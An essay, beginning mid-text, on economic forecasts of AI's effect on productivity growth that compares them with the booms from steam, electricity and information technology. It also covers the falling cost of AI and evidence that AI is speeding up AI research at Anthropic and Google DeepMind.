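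In February 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year for the next decade, which they lowered to about 2.4 per cent in the published version. Byrne and colleagues collected other forecasts from that year for nonfarm business, which ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent and averaged 2.3. All of these forecasts were below the growth rate during the boom. Oliner and colleagues gave a range from about 1½ to just above 3 per cent, with a midpoint of 2¼.

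Labour productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year in 2005–16. Over ten years, growth at that rate raises output per hour by 14 per cent, whereas growth at 2.3 per cent would raise it by 26 per cent. Even the lowest forecast in the collection, Gordon's 2.0 per cent, was too high. The financial crisis explains only part of the error, because the slowdown began before it.

The forecasts depended heavily on TFP growth outside the IT industries, the part of the accounts that economists understand least. In a new projection in 2013, Byrne and colleagues assumed it would be 0.34 per cent a year and got labour productivity growth of 1.8 per cent. Assuming 0.62 per cent, and somewhat faster price declines for IT, gave 2.47 per cent. Either TFP assumption would have been easy to defend, since both lay between the actual rates of about 0.9 per cent during the boom and 0.06 per cent after it.

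### Borrowing the size of an earlier boom

In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. They compared this with the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. They based the estimate on studies of firms that had adopted AI, where workers' productivity grew an average of about 2.6 percentage points a year faster.

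Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, based their estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth on earlier technology booms. American labour productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year in 1984–95 and by 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, so they assumed that an AI boom like the IT boom would add 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. In Europe, growth rose from 1.8 per cent in 1899–1913 to 3.1 per cent in 1921–32, so a boom like electricity's would add 1.3 points. They also assumed that the gains would come after about thirty years, as with earlier technologies. Counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, they expected the gains to begin within a few years of 2024. In their account, the boost ends once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

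This method attributes the entire acceleration to one technology. In Byrne and colleagues' accounts, the measured contribution of IT explains only half of the 1995 acceleration, and the European figure includes whatever else changed between 1913 and 1921. The choice of years matters as much. Aghion and Bunel's IT period runs to 2007 and so includes three years of the slowdown. With Byrne and colleagues' periods and data, the same subtraction would have given 1.5 points instead of 0.8. A boost "the size of the IT boom" can therefore mean 0.7, 0.8 or 1.5 points a year, depending on which change one measures.

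### Borrowing the pace of adoption

Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, take only the speed of adoption from history. They estimate the size of the gain from present-day evidence about AI, using a formula with three factors:

TFP gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

Suppose AI raises productivity by 30 per cent in the tasks where it helps, those tasks make up 20 per cent of the economy, and the share of firms using AI for them rises by 30 percentage points over ten years. TFP then rises by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent, over the decade, which adds 0.18 percentage points to annual growth. If adoption rises by 60 points instead, the gain doubles to 0.36 points a year.

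The 30 per cent is an assumption that OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) made in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They based it on the three most precise estimates from experiments whose results ranged from 14 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding. They modelled slow adoption of AI on the spread of electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and fast adoption on mobile phones. In slides from the OECD's *KI Forum*, the rise in adoption is 40 percentage points for computers and the internet and 60 for mobile phones.

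Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, found that AI's gains would be about 50 per cent larger if adoption followed the mobile-phone path instead of the medium one, and about 40 per cent smaller if it followed the electricity path. Their formula makes gains proportional to adoption, so the first figure comes from adoption rising by 60 points instead of 40, and the second implies a rise of roughly 24 points. The choice of historical precedent alone can therefore change the forecast by a factor of about two and a half.

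For the United States and Britain, the 2025 forecasts range from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. This range reflects different assumptions about AI's abilities as well as the speed of adoption. The slow scenario assumes the abilities of 2023 language models, while the medium and fast scenarios add software that lets those models help with more tasks. Because even the medium and fast scenarios start from 2023 models, they probably underestimate the share of tasks that AI can help with in 2026.

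Early adoption data do not clearly show which path AI is following. In OECD countries with data, the share of businesses using AI rose from about 7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025. These figures count any use of AI, whereas Filippucci and colleagues tried to count only firms that use it in their core business.

### A low forecast without a historical precedent

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast a TFP gain of only about 0.07 points a year, using a similar formula and no historical comparison. As a second method alongside their analogy, Aghion and Bunel applied his formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points. The table compares the inputs behind the two results.

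| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The results differ almost tenfold, although no single input differs by much more than a factor of three. Acemoglu's 0.23 comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raised it to 0.50 because computing costs had been falling by about 22 per cent a year, and a task that is too expensive to automate today may be worth automating in ten years. This is a good reason to think 0.23 is too low. Their 0.60 for exposure is harder to defend, because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require and measures a share of tasks, which they assume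 is close to the share of GDP. The lowest values they considered reasonable gave a combined forecast of 0.07 points, and the highest gave 1.24.

The OECD economists also leave out the last factor. They argue that a worker who finishes a task sooner frees up a desk and a computer as well as labour time, so the whole saving counts as TFP. Including Acemoglu's factor of 0.57 would lower the result in the example above from 0.18 to 0.10 points a year.

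### Comparing the forecasts with the IT boom

The forecasts measure different things, as the next table shows for the United States, in percentage points a year over about ten years.

| Forecast | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | – |
| Aghion and Bunel, from earlier booms | – | 0.8–1.3 |
| OECD economists (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
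| OECD economists (2025) | – | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | – | about 1.5 |

The 0.12 figure for Acemoglu comes from Haskel and Corrado, and the 2024 OECD ranges come from *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms respond to higher TFP by investing in more capital per worker. In the OECD's 2024 forecasts, it rises about one and a half times as much as TFP.

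The OECD's 0.6 points of TFP growth from AI can't be compared directly with IT's 1.50 points to show that AI will matter less than half as much. Of the 1.50 points, 0.78 came from capital deepening, which TFP excludes. The other 0.72 came from making IT more efficiently, whereas the OECD formula covers firms that use AI and ignores any gains in producing it. The closest equivalent in the IT accounts would be spillovers, which are an unknown part of the 0.90 points of TFP growth outside IT production. Estimates of labour productivity growth are more comparable. Filippucci and colleaguesobtain 0.4 to 1.3 points for AI and compare this with estimates of 1 to 1.5 points for the IT boom.

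One also cannot add an AI forecast to an ordinary growth projection. Filippucci and colleagues point out that such projections usually already include some continuing technological progress, and AI may be part of it.

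## Where AI differs from steam, electricity and IT

Steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, largely because engines made up so little of the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI could affect growth much sooner because it starts with a larger share. Software production and delivery already account for about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies. Steam-engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology first appeared.

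The next table compares the weights on the production effect (output weight) and the use effect (income share), in per cent.

| | Output weight | Income share |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Steam, 1830–60 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| IT in the United States, 1973–95 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Software in the United States, 2017–24 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

The output weights for steam and IT include what producers bought from other firms, but the weight for software does not, so the table, if anything, understates software's lead. The last row, however, covers all software, including payroll systems and computer games, and AI's share is smaller. Bontadini and colleagues reply that AI changes how people make software and other knowledge, so it can raise productivity in a large existing industry, whereas steam needed a new industry of its own.

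### An innovation sector that feeds the rest of the economy

Their model divides the economy in two. An innovation sector produces software, research, designs and marketing, and a production sector uses these together with labour and equipment to make everything else. If AI raises TFP in the innovation sector, the economy gains directly, which is the production effect. Knowledge also becomes cheaper, so firms use more of it, which is the use effect. Once growth has settled at its new rate, the boost to labour productivity growth is:

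boost = share × advantage + (share ÷ labour's share of income) × advantage

The share is the innovation sector's share of GDP, which in the model equals the income share of the knowledge it produces. The advantage is how much faster TFP grows in that sector than elsewhere. For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues assume a share of 15 per cent, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points a year and a labour share of 60 per cent. The production effect is then 0.38 points and the use effect 0.63, or 1 point a year in total. For Europe, they assume a share of 10 per cent and an advantage of 1 point, which gives about 0.3 points a year in total. The model does not specify how long an economy takes to reach these rates.

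The American estimate depends heavily on the 2.5 points. TFP in the US software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in nonfarm business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues credit generative AI with the whole increase of 2.6 points, although ChatGPT appeared only about two years before the end of the second period. They also assume that AI will do as much for marketing, design and other research as they think it has done for software. If the gain were confined to a sector with 5 per cent of GDP, closer to the size of software alone, the boost would be a third of a point.

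Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics. They estimate that making and using software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0 per cent annual growth in US labour productivity in 2017–24, and 0.6 points of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17. These figures again count all software, which was already contributing 0.4 points a year before 2017, so the increase is a better guide to AI's effect than the total, as it was for the IT boom. But the increase also includes any contribution from cloud computing and ordinary programs, and they accept that linking it to AI would take further research.

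### Whether AI makes research more productive

In a 2021 article, Crafts distinguished general-purpose technologies from inventions in the method of invention, which make research and development itself more productive. Hybrid corn is the usual example of the second kind, because it gave breeders a method for developing better varieties for each locality, though it had little use outside farming. Steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies but not inventions in the method of invention. Crafts classed IT and deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models, as both.

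A better way of doing research can keep raising growth after everyone has adopted it. Crafts saw the essence of the industrial revolution as a new method of invention that sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than rapid productivity growth at the time. He thought AI might also be such a method, and he expected it to have an effect sooner than steam or electricity did. In *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), a University of Sussex press release about the article, he cited better science, higher research spending and more developed capital markets as reasons.

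IT's history counts against the optimistic view, because IT belongs to the same two categories as AI and its productivity boom lasted only about nine years. Making research easier evidently does not guarantee a lasting rise in productivity growth.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, but growth returned to normal once nearly all of them had one. The dynamo kept improving and led to further innovations such as redesigned factories, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive. The paper concludes that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The same researchers updated the evidence in spring 2026 in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus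 from GenAI*.

AI's resemblance to the dynamo is strongest in its continuing improvement. Through 2024, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. AI has also led to many further innovations, from coding assistants to software agents that carry out a series of steps on their own. The resemblance was weakest in adoption in 2025, when about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. By March 2026, 17 per cent did. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

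Baily and colleagues compare AI to the microscope as a research tool, describing uses such as restoring imperfect telescope images, analysing large bodies of text and drafting grant applications. In their data, scientists accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude models but 0.9 per cent of American employment. AI-related patents rose by about half after 2018, and about 60 listed companies now mention AI in connection with research each quarter.

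Nearly all of this evidence measures how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover. Patents on AI show that people are doing research into AI, but not that AI is improving research in other fields. Early versions of the 2025 paper cited a study as direct evidence, which reported large gains in materials science. Baily and colleagues removed it after its author's university questioned whether the work was genuine, and they wrote that credible evidence of AI's effect on research was still needed.

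Their 2026 article argues that AI may not raise productivity growth even if it helps researchers. Earlier digital tools, including older forms of machine learning, contributed to the productivity growth of recent decades, and their effect may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to match their contribution just to keep growth at its current rate.

### How fast the cost is falling

The cost of AI appears to be falling much faster than the cost of steam power or semiconductors did. The cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell by 1.7 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910. Semiconductor prices fell by about 43 per cent a year relative to those of other goods in 1996–2004, according to growth accounts for the IT boom. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which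 are standard tests of AI models. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 92 per cent a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computing power and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century to 1973. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold fall per year on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

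The results depend as much on the method as on the test. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses three methods to measure the prices that AI companies charge. The table shows its results, converted to percentages, alongside the others.

| What became cheaper | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| A horsepower in a Lancashire mill | 1870–1910 | 1.7% |
| Semiconductors, relative to other goods | 1996–2004 | about 43% |
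| AI at a fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | since 2023 | about 92% |
| AI, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2025–26 | about 52% |
| AI, by the usual method for software (Zhu) | 2025–26 | about 10% |
| AI, per completed task (Zhu) | 2025–26 | none |

The usual method tracks the price of the same model from month to month, so it misses the gain when a company launches a better model at the old price. The quality-adjusted index includes that gain. The price per task stopped falling because newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text too. The 52 per cent estimate is uncertain. It changed by about two-thirds when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

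A horsepower did the same job in 1910 as in 1870, and the mill's figure covered the full cost of supplying it. Firms don't buy benchmark scores, however. Many customers move to newer, more expensive models instead of buying last year's performance at a discount, and they also pay people to check the results. The quality-adjusted index is the AI measure closest to the semiconductor figure, and on that comparison AI is improving only somewhat faster than chips did during the IT boom.

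Even a genuine 92 per cent fall in the cost of AI adds little to productivity growth while spending on AI is a small share of GDP. Suppose firms spend 0.1 per cent of GDP on AI, and a year later the same services cost 92 per cent less. The saving is 0.092 per cent of GDP. An industry with 5.4 per cent of GDP would save as much if its costs fell by 1.7 per cent, the rate for steam power. If firms then bought no more AI than before, their spending would shrink to about a thirteenth and the next year's saving would be tiny. The effect on growth therefore depends on how much more AI they buy as it gets cheaper. So far demand seems to be growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

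### If AI can replace workers and researchers

Multiplying a share by a rate of improvement works only within a limited range. Bontadini and colleagues trace the rule to a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten, which approximates how a change in one industry affects a competitive economy. OECD economists tested the rule by adding terms for bottlenecks and for barriers that keep workers and capital from moving between industries. These additions usually changed the results little, but the forecast gains from AI were already modest.

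Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI could be a revolutionary technology, not just a general-purpose one, if it eventually replaces human labour. In that case, today's software share would be a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity growth, because wages make up around 60 per cent of national income and AI could take over much of the work they pay for. Diminishing returns to equipment would also weaken, since machines that do people's work need fewer people to run them.

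AI would differ most from earlier technologies if it could do AI research. Each improvement would then help produce the next, raising the rate of technical progress, which growth accounting takes as given. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

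The usual reply is that the tasks left to people limit the total gain. If a job takes ten hours and AI does eight hours of it at almost no cost, output per hour of human work rises fivefold. AI's share of the job's cost is then small again because AI is so cheap, and nearly all the remaining cost is the two hours that a person still works. Even an AI a thousand times better at the same eight hours' work would therefore add almost nothing.

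This is a good objection to unlimited growth, but a weaker one to very fast growth. If the whole economy were like that job and the change took twenty years, labour productivity would grow by more than 8 per cent a year, far above any forecast based on earlier booms. The limit would also rise each time AI learned to do part of the last two hours' work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks will stay with people, and for how long. Some tasks clearly have stayed with people so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

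If AI speeds up AI research, AI companies should see the effect first. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

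Tadepalli (2026) applies the bottleneck argument to these figures in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, he models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubled effective research labour and computing power stayed the same, progress would speed up by only 46 per cent (2^0.55 = 1.46). For progress to double, computing power would have to double as well. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to expand computing power at the same rate as research labour, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

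Whether the extra computing power should count as an effect of AI is partly a matter of convention. Bontadini and colleagues count the additional capital that firms buy because AI has made that capital more productive. But the distinction between software and computing power matters for future growth, since a company can copy software at almost no cost but has to pay for chips.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress up to that point. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code by then, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account of the report. The lack of a significant speed-up is what one would expect if the remaining human work limits how fast the laboratory can progress.

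At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress if research were also getting harder, or the situation may have changed since the report. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would settle the question.

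Even a confirmed doubling at every laboratory would not double productivity growth elsewhere, because other firms would still have to put the better models to use. But it would undermine forecasts that assume AI's abilities will stay the same for ten years.

### A sample of successes

Economists study steam, electricity and IT because all three transformed the economy. Baily and colleagues' 2025 paper lists general-purpose technologies from the domestication of plants to the internet, and the list contains no failures because wide adoption is part of the definition. It can therefore show how long successful technologies took to produce benefits, but not how often technologies that looked equally promising had little effect.

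Baily and colleagues offer a partial answer by judging generative AI on features that can be observed early, such as the further innovations it prompts. This is better than assuming that AI belongs with steam, electricity and IT. But one of their three criteria is wide adoption, which a technology can meet only by succeeding. They call profitable large-scale use the ultimate test, and in 2025 they found few examples of it. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) doubt that AI is the same kind of technology. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, they argue that it is better understood as a large technical system, a network of interdependent parts like a railway or a power grid.

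Baily and colleagues cite two predictions about computing as evidence that technology forecasts are unreliable. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. A 1949 book foresaw machines that read handwriting, and the US Post Office began to make significant use of them about fifty years later. In both cases the technology was late rather than an outright failure, and two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate. Such an estimate would require a list of the technologies that informed people at the time expected to transform the economy, including those now largely forgotten.

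Without such a list, the productivity boost from an earlier boom can only be used to estimate what AI will add if it succeeds. For example, Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 points a year would become an expected gain of about 0.5 if AI had a two-in-three chance of matching the IT boom and would otherwise add nothing. That probability is only illustrative, but leaving it out means treating success as certain. This mistake could be expensive, because companies are investing in data centres and power stations that they cannot easily use for anything else. Baily and colleagues (2026) warn that when earlier forecasts of this kind proved wrong, the excess capacity did substantial damage.
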